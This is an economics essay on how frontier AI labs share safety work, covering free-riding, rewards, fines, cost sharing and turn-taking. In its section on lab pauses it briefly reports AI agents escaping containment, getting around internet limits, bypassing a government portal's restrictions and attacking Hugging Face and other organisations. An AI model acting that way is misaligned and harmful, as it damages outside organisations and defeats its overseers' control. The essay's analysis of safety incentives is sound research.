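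The group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

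These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but not what Anthropic does with the time. If its staff find a better way to protect weights, its next model will be harder to steal even if rivals reach the same capabilities almost on schedule. If they publish an alignment method, other labs can use it. Research done during the delay might therefore benefit everyone, even though one lab's restraint cannot substitute for restraint by the others.

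Anthropic may have had enough reason to delay without meaning to volunteer, if the delay reduces its own expected losses from theft and misbehaviour by more than it costs in lost business. Its rivals also benefit, but mainly because their competitive position improves.

The cost of the pause to Anthropic is uncertain. It had released two new models on 9 November, and all its existing models stayed on sale. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

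### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. The first is that several of the company's own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July. The second is early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

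In September, an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks and which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

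No other lab could have repaired OpenAI's containment, so OpenAI could not wait for another lab to do it. The repairs protected OpenAI from another scandal and the organisations its agents might have attacked from harm, but they did little to contain other labs' agents. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Waiting for a rival to act also cannot explain one of OpenAI's slower disclosures. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI may not have noticed the breach immediately. But if it knew earlier, no other lab could have reported the breach, so OpenAI more likely stayed silent because disclosure would be embarrassing and the harm fell on someone else.

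The pauses came at an awkward time for OpenAI. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) writes that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage.

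Outsiders cannot easily check that cost. Liu quotes online sceptics who suspected that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A training pause could free some chips for customers, although there is no evidence that this was the motive.

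Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs. In a volunteer's dilemma, OpenAI would want one rival to pause so that OpenAI could keep going. Altman instead wanted a joint pause, which makes more sense if a lab that pauses alone falls behind and leaves most of the danger in place.

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines for arguing, with evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. One lab can provide such guidelines for all, since rivals can copy them for free, but each lab would still have to gather evidence about its own training runs. OpenAI needed such guidelines to restart its own work, so publishing them probably cost it little extra.

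### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the exchange of tests

The Chinese lab Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test.

Potential victims of hacking are the people most likely to benefit from Kimi's missing hacking skills. Moonshot alone cannot protect them, because an attacker can choose another model or try to train those skills back into Kimi. Moonshot's sacrifice does the most good if Kimi would otherwise have been the best hacking tool that attackers could freely download. A lab that releases a model's weights gives up the chance to monitor users or cut them off, so it has more reason than other labs to remove dangerous skills during training. Kimi's lower score may have lost Moonshot some computer security customers, but it may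 have made the release easier to defend to governments.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic arranged to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results that August. Each lab learned how its models behaved in tests it had not designed, and anyone could read the findings.

A lab cannot act as its own outside tester, so the two labs tested each other's models. Each received a service in exchange for the one it provided, whereas a volunteer gets nothing from those who hold back. Google, xAI and other labs could learn from the published results without having tested anyone, but two labs were enough to make the exchange worthwhile. Each of the two also had a commercial interest in the results, since any weakness it found in a competitor's model would make its own look better.

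### Five explanations for too little safety work

Labs might neglect safety work for at least four reasons besides waiting for another lab to do it. They may be racing each other, the harm may fall on outsiders, they may doubt the danger, or they may lack the people and ideas to do the work. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Another developer enters | A rival publishes a safety method | Safety work becomes cheaper | A developer has no rivals |
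|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting for a volunteer** | Each existing lab is less likely to act | Others adopt the method and drop their own versions | Labs do more | It does any work worth more to it than the cost |
| **Race pressure** | Labs usually take more risks | Others adopt it if it doesn't slow them down | Labs do more if the work takes less time, but saving money matters less | It slows down and takes more care |
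| **Harm to outsiders** | Little change | Others adopt it if customers or courts make that worthwhile | Labs do more, but still too little | It still does too little |
| **Disbelief in the risk** | Little change, unless the newcomer is more worried | Others ignore it, unless it comes with convincing evidence | Little change, unless the work is almost free | It still does little |
| **Scarce researchers or ideas** | Labs compete for the same people | Others adopt it quickly and build on it | Cheaper computing power helps less than more trained researchers | It can hire more easily but may still lack ideas |

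When costs are private, the first prediction in the top row still holds, though a newcomer can then raise the chance that somebody acts.

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a lab in a race loses more by volunteering, and a lab that underestimates a danger also underestimates its own benefit from removing it. It matters which explanation accounts for a given gap, because a payment that would persuade a free-rider might do nothing for a lab that does not know how to solve the problem.

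### Which predictions the evidence can test

Comparing how often tasks go undone as the number of labs changes is unlikely to settle whether the model fits. In the symmetric equilibrium with r at 0.5, a task goes undone 42% of the time with five labs and 46% with ten. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,000 comparable tasks at each group size. The difference between two labs and five is larger, but detecting it would still take more than 100 tasks at each size. The leading labs have faced far fewer comparable tasks, and AI has changed a great deal as new developers have arrived.

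There is also no clean test of what happens when the cost of safety work falls. As AI does more of the work of building AI, safety research may need fewer hours of human labour, but each researcher and each chip also becomes more productive in capabilities research. A lab that moves 100 people to safety research may now give up more progress than it would have a year earlier, so the full cost of safety work, including that lost progress, could rise even while its direct cost falls.

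Every leading developer has rivals, so the last column cannot be tested directly. The nearest substitute is work that only one lab can do, such as containing its own agents. OpenAI did that work, but only after serious incidents. Its earlier shortfall cannot have come from waiting for another lab to volunteer. The remaining possible causes are race pressure, harm that falls on outsiders, underestimation of the risk, and technical difficulty.

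Labs' responses to published methods are more promising evidence, but they are ambiguous. If other labs adopt a new method and stop working on their own versions, they may have been free-riding, or they may have been stuck until somebody else had the idea. It would count as free-riding if they could have done the work earlier but held back because they expected a rival to do it. Internal planning documents might show this, but public statements probably won't, because a company has little to gain by admitting that it was waiting for others to do the work.

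The slowdowns of 2026 provide a partial test. If pausing were a best-shot good, OpenAI's pauses should have made Anthropic less willing to delay its own training, but Anthropic followed within months. It may have been responding to the same dangers, since Amodei had argued in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. OpenAI's pauses may also have made the delay easier, because a lab loses less ground by slowing down when a rival has lost time too. Those pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, although the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Either way, the sequence is less consistent with a search for a single volunteer than with a race in which restraint makes further restraint easier.

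In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories know the industry well, but competitive pressure is also a more respectable reason for not slowing down than free-riding or lost profits. Their statement is good evidence that many employees think there is a race, but weaker evidence of how much each company would do without one.

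Outright disbelief in the risk seems unlikely to explain what the leading US labs have done. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call to slow down on the day he made it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. However, agreeing in public requires little sacrifice, and those who agree may differ widely on how much caution is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues think that would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. A lab that is too optimistic about this could stop its safety work too soon, even if it sincerely believes that AI is dangerous.

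A shortage of researchers cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found more than 100 technical employees to move to safety work once it chose to. Some of the apparent shortage therefore comes from how labs assign their staff. Ideas may be harder to find than staff. Engineers who can run a large training job can probably help secure it, but they may not know how to align a system more capable than themselves. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that anyone is within a year or two of aligning such a system with high confidence, even with AI's help.

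### When private benefits are enough

Self-interest can explain much of what the labs have done, without assuming that any of them volunteered. OpenAI would have had reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had no competitors, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic gains from protecting its own weights, and its reputation for caution helps it recruit. The Senate is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI has legal and political reasons to prevent another.

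Government action can be expensive for a lab. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A lab that avoids such an order keeps its sales, which alone might cover the cost of a good deal of testing. This benefit is also largely private, since a rival's testing will not keep a lab's unsafe model on the market.

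Private benefits are less likely to motivate a lab to do research that helps every lab equally and brings it little credit. The deception test would be an example if building it taught a lab nothing special about its own model. It would be good evidence of a volunteer's dilemma if several labs wanted a task of this kind done and could afford it, but each left it to the others. There is no documented case of this among the pauses, ratings and exchanges of 2025 and 2026. That does not show that such cases are rare, because labs don't announce tests that nobody built and have no reason to publish their deliberations about them.

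## Rewards, penalties and shared costs

Labs would have more reason to do research that helps them all if a government or foundation paid those that did it, a regulator penalised those that didn't, or the labs shared the cost.

### How payments change r

Suppose again that the deception test is worth 10 to each of five labs and costs 5 to build, so r is 0.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each lab builds it with probability 0.16, and no lab builds it 42% of the time.

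If a foundation pays 2 to every lab that builds the test, the net cost falls from 5 to 3, and r falls to 0.3. Each lab then builds with probability 0.26, and the chance that nobody builds drops to 22%.

Suppose that a regulator instead fines each lab 2 if it doesn't build the test. Building still gives a lab 5, but holding back gives it 2 less than before. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the chance that no other lab builds is 0.3, as with the reward. A lab's decision depends only on the gap between the two payoffs, and a reward and a fine of the same size change that gap equally.

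A regulator could also impose the fine only if nobody builds the test. Each lab then has 12 at stake instead of 10, so r falls only to 5/12, or about 0.42.

| Policy | r | Chance that a given lab builds | Chance that nobody builds | Average total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 16% | 42% | 0 |
| **Reward of 2 for each builder** | 0.3 | 26% | 22% | 2.6 |
| **Fine of 2 for each non-builder** | 0.3 | 26% | 22% | 7.4 |
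| **Fine of 2 for every lab if nobody builds** | 0.42 | 20% | 33% | 3.3 |

A reward of 4 would cut the chance of failure to 6%, the same as if the labs were superrational. A reward or fine above 5 would be wasteful because all five labs would build the test, at a total cost of 25, when one lab could build it for 5.

Payments can also turn a task back into a volunteer's dilemma. In the earlier example where competitive losses raised the full cost to 12, no lab would build the test, even if it expected no other lab to do so. A reward of more than 2 would make the test worth building for a lab acting alone, and a reward of 7 would lower r to 0.5. The funder would then be paying mostly for lost business rather than research.

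### Why rewards usually cost less than fines

The reward and the fine have the same effect on the labs' choices, but the fine moves almost three times as much money because, on average, 1.3 labs build the test and earn the reward, while 3.7 do not and are fined. Moving money also has administrative costs, such as collecting taxes, checking claims and handling appeals. If these come to 20% of the sum transferred, the reward costs about 0.5 to run and the fine about 1.5.

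Leshem and Tabbach (2016), in *Solving the Volunteer's Dilemma*, compare rewards and punishments by adding up the expected cost of helping, the expected harm and the expected cost of transfers. They find that rewards give the lowest total for nearly any number of players and any ratio of the cost of helping to the harm, because the players' efforts are substitutes. When one helper is enough, most people can reasonably do nothing, and punishing them all is expensive. They think this helps explain why the law seldom obliges people to help others but often offers rewards for whistle-blowing and for information about wanted criminals.

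In the five-lab example, fines become cheaper to run than rewards if the harm is so large that more than half the labs should build the test, because rewards then outnumber fines. The threshold is a total harm of 16 times the cost of building. The labs' own losses from having no test add up to 50, or 10 times the cost, so rewards are cheaper. If people outside the industry lose another 70, the total is 24 times the cost, and fines become slightly cheaper. With ten labs, the threshold is 512 times the cost.

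The argument for rewards also fails when every lab must act. In the earlier example of model weights, three labs each had to spend 4 on protection. A fine of 5 for leaving weights exposed would make protection the better choice whatever the other labs did. All three would comply, so the regulator would collect no fines. A reward of 5 would also persuade all three, but the funder would pay 15.

Fines for not volunteering are also hard to apply fairly. Before fining labs for not building a deception test, a regulator would have to know that such a test was possible and which labs could have built it. A reward doesn't require this knowledge, because a lab that wants it will come forward with the test. Security rules are easier to write, because every lab with dangerous weights has the same duty to protect them.

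### A fixed sum for volunteers to share

A funder that promises 2 to every builder doesn't know the total bill in advance. It can limit the bill by setting aside a fixed sum and dividing it equally among the labs that build the test. If the sum is 2, the chance that none of the five labs builds falls from 42% to 29%, and the funder pays 1.4 on average. A prize of 2 for one builder chosen at random would be worth the same to each lab on average.

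*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2015) studies rewards of this kind in tasks that may need more than one volunteer. Its model, like that of Peña and colleagues, follows a large population in which behaviour with a higher payoff becomes more common. When a task needs several volunteers, a population in which nobody volunteers remains stable as long as the reward fund is smaller than one volunteer's cost. Once the fund exceeds that cost, a lone volunteer gains overall even if the task fails, so volunteering can spread.

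A small shared reward can greatly increase the chance of success. Without a reward, eight labs facing a task that needs two volunteers, with b at 10 and c at 4, have no chance of success in the symmetric equilibrium. With a shared reward of 5, Chen and colleagues' equation has a single stable solution, in which each lab volunteers with probability 0.32 and the task succeeds 79% of the time. Success is worth 80 to the eight labs together, much more than the reward.

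Chen and colleagues also find that larger groups can volunteer more if the fund grows in proportion to the group. In some cases, the share of volunteers jumps once the group reaches a certain size and stays high even if the group later shrinks.

Volunteers in this model receive the reward even if the task fails, but Chen and colleagues note that real funders may pay only for success. If a task needs two labs, paying only for success would bring back the original problem, because a lab acting alone would again bear the full cost and get nothing. A funder that wants two independent investigations of a danger may therefore have to pay for the first before anyone has agreed to do the second.

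### Splitting the cost

Labs could also make volunteering cheaper without outside money. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyse a game in which the volunteers divide the cost equally. A lab is indifferent between volunteering and holding back when

b(1 − p)^(n−1) = c × (1 − (1 − p)^n)/(np).

The left-hand side is the benefit of volunteering, which matters only when nobody else volunteers. The right-hand side is a volunteer's average share of the cost. In the five-lab example, that share is about 3 instead of 5, so splitting the cost helps as much as a reward of 2 for each builder. The table gives the chance that nobody builds when r is 0.5.

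| Number of labs | Each builder pays in full | Builders split the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 35% | 17% |
| 5 | 42% | 22% |
| 10 | 46% | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 28% |

Sharing the cost makes success more likely in groups of any size, but larger groups still fail more often. A lab in a large group might expect other volunteers to reduce its share of the cost, but those volunteers would also make its help unnecessary.

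Each lab also does better than if it built the test alone. With five labs, its expected payoff is about 7, compared with 5 when every builder pays in full. Choosing one volunteer by lot to pay the full cost would give the same average cost, but Weesie and Franzen show that risk-averse people are more willing to volunteer if they split it.

To test the theory, Weesie and Franzen sent questionnaires to 850 students at the University of Berne and analysed 465 replies. Each student chose whether to volunteer in a group of two, four or eight. A volunteer secured 100 points for everyone in the group, at a cost of 40 or 80 points. The students expected 100 points to be worth 10 Swiss francs, but everyone received 10 francs.

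| Group size and cost | Volunteered, paying in full | Volunteered, splitting the cost | Groups with a volunteer, paying in full | Groups with a volunteer, splitting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2, cost 40** | 46% | 66% | 71% | 88% |
| **4, cost 40** | 24% | 41% | 67% | 88% |
| **8, cost 40** | 24% | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| **2, cost 80** | 21% | 53% | 38% | 78% |
| **4, cost 80** | 18% | 25% | 55% | 68% |
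| **8, cost 80** | 15% | 29% | 73% | 94% |

Sharing the cost significantly increased volunteering overall, as predicted. It made no clear difference in groups of eight at the lower cost, but each percentage comes from only about 40 students. The prediction about larger groups failed, as in other experiments. At the higher cost with sharing, the theory had success falling from 55% in pairs to 39% in groups of eight, whereas the students' choices imply a rise from 78% to 94%. (Weesie and Franzen calculated the group figures from individual answers.)

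Labs can split the cost of a task only if they know who else is working on it. Two labs that secretly build the same test each pay the full cost. To share it, they would have to divide the work beforehand or agree that the labs that offered to help will reimburse the one that does it. Weesie and Franzen point out that coordinating and monitoring several volunteers also has costs. Labs could easily divide a test made up of many separate scenarios, but not a single new idea for detecting deception.

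### When each volunteer makes the work cheaper

Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, find that larger groups can do better if costs fall fast enough as volunteers join. They set the benefit at 1 and the cost to each of k volunteers at c^k. If a lone volunteer bears a cost of 0.2, two volunteers bear 0.04 each and three bear 0.008 each, so the total cost also falls.

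The effect of group size depends on the cost to a lone volunteer. When that cost is below about 0.15, the equilibrium condition implies that each additional lab makes success more likely. Between about 0.15 and 0.35, adding labs first lowers the chance of success and then raises it. Above 0.35, adding labs always lowers it. At a cost of 0.5, the chance of failure rises from 11% with two labs to 20% with five and 23% with ten, not much better than when labs share the cost equally.

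The result has limited practical importance because, in the range where every extra lab helps, two labs would already fail less than once in a thousand attempts. The formula also uses one number for both the initial cost and the speed at which costs fall, so the model doesn't cover tasks that are costly for one lab but much less costly when several labs share them.

Disclosing a shared danger might cost each lab less when others disclose it too, if the main cost is losing customers to rivals that keep quiet. When a second lab admits to the same flaw, customers have fewer alternatives, and if every lab does, none loses customers to another over it. Joint publication could therefore remove most of the cost of disclosure. Building a deception test jointly wouldn't save nearly as much, since five labs working together still have to write and check the same test.

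### What the joint and public funds pay for

AI companies already pool some money for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million, created in October 2023. The companies that founded the Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) all contributed, as did several philanthropic funders. In the second of the fund's two rounds of grants so far, 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals received more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. One of these projects is close to the deception test. In it, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents from their outward behaviour. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

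The British government's Alignment Project is larger. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it began in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support it, as do public bodies and charities from several countries. The programme funded 60 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, and the programme rejected more than nine in ten applications.

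The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. According to *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The first round drew so many applicants that a shortage of willing researchers is unlikely to explain the change.

Individual labs also fund outside research. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to researchers studying the safety of models with downloadable weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company had recently released two such models, so it has a direct interest in the findings. The credits may also cost it less than their face value if it has spare computing power.

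The announcements mostly describe what the projects aim to do, so it is too early to judge the funds by their results. But the sums are small by industry standards. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a thousandth of its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026. A grant of £450,000 can support a university team for some time, but it would hardly change r for a leading lab if doing the work meant delaying a major model.

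A joint fund has its own free-rider problem. In the five-lab example, paying 2 to every builder costs 2.6 on average, or about 0.5 per lab. If the labs finance the reward themselves, each lab's expected payoff rises from 5 to about 6.5. But any one lab would do even better if the other four paid for the fund. Meta and xAI are not named as supporters of either the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project, yet both can use any research the grantees publish.

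### Does outside money replace the labs' own work?

Unlike paying labs to volunteer, paying somebody else to do the work can make it less likely that the work gets done. Suppose a government funds a university team that has a 30% chance of building the deception test, and the five labs know this. Each lab now has another potential volunteer to wait for. A lab is indifferent between building the test and waiting only if the chance that neither the university nor another lab builds it is still 0.5, so each lab's own chance of building falls from 16% to 8%. The chance that nobody builds the test rises from 42% to 46%.

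Like a promise from one of the labs, the grant does harm in this equilibrium unless the university has more than a 58% chance of success. Above that level, the labs stop work and the public depends entirely on the university. A funder could avoid the problem by finding out whether the university succeeds before the labs decide, but that would take time.

Experiments suggest that people free-ride less than this equilibrium predicts, so labs might not cut their own work so sharply. A public grant also adds to the total if no lab would ever have done the work alone, as with the test that costs 20, because the grant then replaces nothing.

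Much of the Alignment Project's research seems to be of this kind. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are looking for ways to make training outcomes more predictable. These projects are uncertain and could take years to help any particular lab. The AI Safety Fund's grants for monitoring agents and testing their hacking skills are closer to work that labs do for their own models, so they carry a greater risk of replacing it.

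A lab's donation could also come out of its own safety budget. The Alignment Project's announcement gives the size of OpenAI's contribution but not what OpenAI would otherwise have spent. To find out whether outside funding adds anything, researchers would need to compare labs' plans before and after a grant, ideally across similar topics where only some received money.

Funders can reduce the risk by paying for things that make the labs' work cheaper. If a university publishes a good collection of deceptive model outputs that lowers the cost of building the test from 5 to 3, the chance that nobody builds the test falls to 22%, as it would with a reward of 2. The university does part of the work without giving the labs a reason to wait for the rest.

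### Safety pledges backed by penalties

For tasks that every developer must do, penalties may work better if they apply only to developers that have promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers in which safe development is slower and costs more. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. A developer that has cut corners may lose everything in a disaster.

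When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster as follows:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What they do without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe development | Develop unsafely |
| **33% to 78%** | Safe development | Develop unsafely |
| **Above 78%** | Safe development | Develop safely |

In this model, intervention is needed only in the middle range of risk. Penalising all unsafe development would help there, but it would also slow developers down when the risk was low. A regulator may not know the risk until the technology is in wide use, when it could be too late to change course.

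Han and colleagues instead let each of two developers choose whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can impose a penalty that slows the violator's progress. Developers that refuse to pledge face no penalty, but many of their rivals will be safe only with a partner that has pledged, so refusing still has a drawback.

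In simulations where successful strategies spread through a population of 100, this arrangement produced more safe development in the middle range than penalties alone, without discouraging unsafe development when the risk was low. The arrangement depended on effective enforcement, because some developers signed the pledge and broke it when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

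The model's definition of low risk is troubling for advanced AI because it treats a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast and keep their winnings 70% of the time, so on average they do slightly better than two safe ones. The calculation excludes people outside the race. If a disaster would harm them too, safe development could be better for society even when the risk is much lower, and letting developers opt out of the pledge would then be dangerous.

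OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to set up a standards body that might enforce such pledges. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the three were working on it, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the body would need penalties that hurt rule-breakers more than they hurt the members who impose them.

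The same body could charge its members dues and pay whichever of them builds the deception test. Chen and colleagues find that a shared reward changes behaviour in the same way whether the money comes from outside or from compulsory contributions. Compulsory dues would stop members from free-riding on the fund, though a lab could still avoid paying by not joining the body.

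## Assigning the work by turns, defaults and organised volunteering

Labs can also decide who will do the work without using rewards or penalties to change the payoffs. In a volunteer's dilemma, a lab that knows no other will act will do the work without further pressure, so the labs only need a method they all accept for choosing who does this task and later ones.

### Taking turns

Suppose again that the deception test is worth 10 to each of three labs and costs 4 to build. If the labs take turns at such tasks, each builds every third test and averages 8.7 per task, compared with 6 in the symmetric equilibrium. Turn-taking can start without discussion. Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2021), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer’s dilemma*, point out that a group of identical players has no obvious volunteer until it has played together for a while. Suppose Lab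 A happens to be the only volunteer for one task and Lab B for the next. Lab C is then the obvious choice for the third, and the labs can repeat that order afterwards, provided each can see who did the earlier tasks.

Przepiorka and colleagues had 192 people in Utrecht play 48 rounds in fixed groups of three. A volunteer secured 80 cents for every member, usually at a cost of 50 cents to themselves. At those payoffs, nobody would volunteer in 49% of rounds in the symmetric equilibrium. In some groups, one member's cost was 30 cents. Earlier experiments had found that groups with equal costs often take turns, while groups in which one member has a lower cost usually leave the work to that member. This second arrangement earns the group 210 cents a round, compared with about 197 if they take turns. But the member who does the work then earns 50 cents a round instead of 70, while the other two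 earn 80.

Przepiorka and colleagues expected people who care about others' payoffs to favour taking turns, but groups with more of these people took turns less. In their second study, making one member stand out without lowering that member's cost of volunteering was not enough to make them the regular volunteer.

In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, Kloosterman and Mago (2023) studied pairs of players in a game with no fixed end. Most pairs with equal costs took turns. When the higher cost moved between the players at random, the player with the lower cost volunteered more often, but pairs did not coordinate perfectly. When one player had the higher cost throughout, behaviour varied widely between pairs. Labs probably resemble these last pairs most, since differences in their costs tend to persist.

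Skipping a turn leaves a lab worse off in the long run only if the others refuse to cover for it. With b at 10 and c at 4, the lab loses 6 once by skipping. If the other two labs then do all the later tasks themselves, it saves 4 on each turn it would have taken, so after two more missed turns it has saved 8, which is more than it lost.

Strict turns also ignore changes in cost. Suppose two labs share a series of tasks, and each task costs each lab either 2 or 6 with equal probability. If they alternate, the average cost per task is 4. If they can swap whenever the lab on duty faces a cost of 6 and the other a cost of 2, the average falls to 3. Neither has to prove its cost, because both gain from the swap. The lab on duty trades a cost of 6 now for a later turn that costs 4 on average, and the other accepts a cost of 2 now to avoid that later turn. Leo (2017), in *Taking turns*, modelled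 and tested such swaps between two people and found them surprisingly efficient, even compared with schemes that use payments.

Turns may suit routine work better than research. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, studied a related game in which both players want to act, but their combined payoff is highest if only one does. Players tended to take turns when the value of acting varied little, as with mundane tasks. When the value varied widely, as with difficult tasks that call for particular skills, each player acted only when they had a lot to gain. Labs could take turns updating a shared set of tests, but they would probably specialise when inventing new ones.

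### Sharing a task over and over

When labs split the cost of each task, a lab that drops out may still get the benefit. Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the repeated volunteer’s dilemma with equal cost sharing*, ask how much players must care about the future for such an arrangement to last. They need not care about it at all with one volunteer, and must care about it most with two. Beyond two, cooperation becomes easier as the number of volunteers rises. It is also easier in larger groups.

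A simplified calculation shows why cooperation is hardest to sustain with two volunteers. A lab that volunteers alone has no reason to quit, because the task would then go undone. If two labs split 4 units of work and one drops out, it saves 2 units, because its partner finishes the job. Suppose the others respond by leaving every later task to the lab that dropped out. It then does 4 units each time instead of 2. The pair can therefore cooperate only if each lab gives all future tasks together at least as much weight as the present one. With four volunteers, dropping out saves only 1 unit and adds 3 units to the lab's share of each later task, so a third as much weight is enough.

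Amir and colleagues conclude that having everybody volunteer is the best arrangement, since it is also the fairest and most obvious. They assume that the labs can divide the work without raising its total cost. They also assume that tasks keep coming, but a lab that expects AI development to be unrecognisable in two years has little reason to fear losing its partners' help after that.

### What happens if nobody volunteers

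A group can also agree on a default. Goldlücke and Tröger (2023), in *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks*, study tasks that a group must assign immediately and without payments. The most familiar method is the any-volunteer rule:

1. All members say at the same time whether they volunteer.
2. If anyone does, a volunteer chosen at random does the task.
3. If no one does, a member chosen at random from the whole group does it.

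The task always gets done under this rule, so the only question is which lab does it. If the labs are identical, asking for volunteers achieves nothing, because a lab that volunteers alone is certain to get the task, while if all n labs stay silent, each has only a one-in-n chance of getting it. Asking for volunteers becomes useful when some labs would do the task better than others and all of them benefit from the quality of the work.

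Goldlücke and Tröger compare this with a two-volunteers rule, under which a volunteer does the task only if at least two members volunteer. If only one member volunteers, the group picks one of the others at random.

Sparing a lone volunteer makes silence risky, though it seems perverse because that lab is probably the best one for the job. If an able lab in a group of five expects no other volunteers, staying silent cuts its chance of getting the job from 100% to 20% under the any-volunteer rule, but raises it from zero to 20% under the two-volunteers rule. If one other lab volunteers under the two-volunteers rule, the able lab can ensure that a good lab does the work by volunteering too, though it then has an even chance of doing the work itself.

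Goldlücke and Tröger prove that in any group of three or more, the two-volunteers rule has an equilibrium in which every member does better than under random assignment, however great the burden of the task. The any-volunteer rule doesn't guarantee this, because nobody volunteers if the burden is greater than the difference in quality between the best possible member and the average one.

The table gives the average quality of the work for five labs. Each lab privately knows how good its own test would be, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, and all five labs get the value of whichever test is run. The last row is an example from Goldlücke and Tröger with the numbers multiplied by ten, and the other rows change only the cost.

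| Cost to the builder | Random assignment | Any-volunteer rule | Two-volunteers rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| **4** | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| **10** | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

When the cost of volunteering is 2, good labs volunteer readily, and the two-volunteers rule does harm because it passes over labs that volunteer alone. At higher costs, the rule brings a modest gain.

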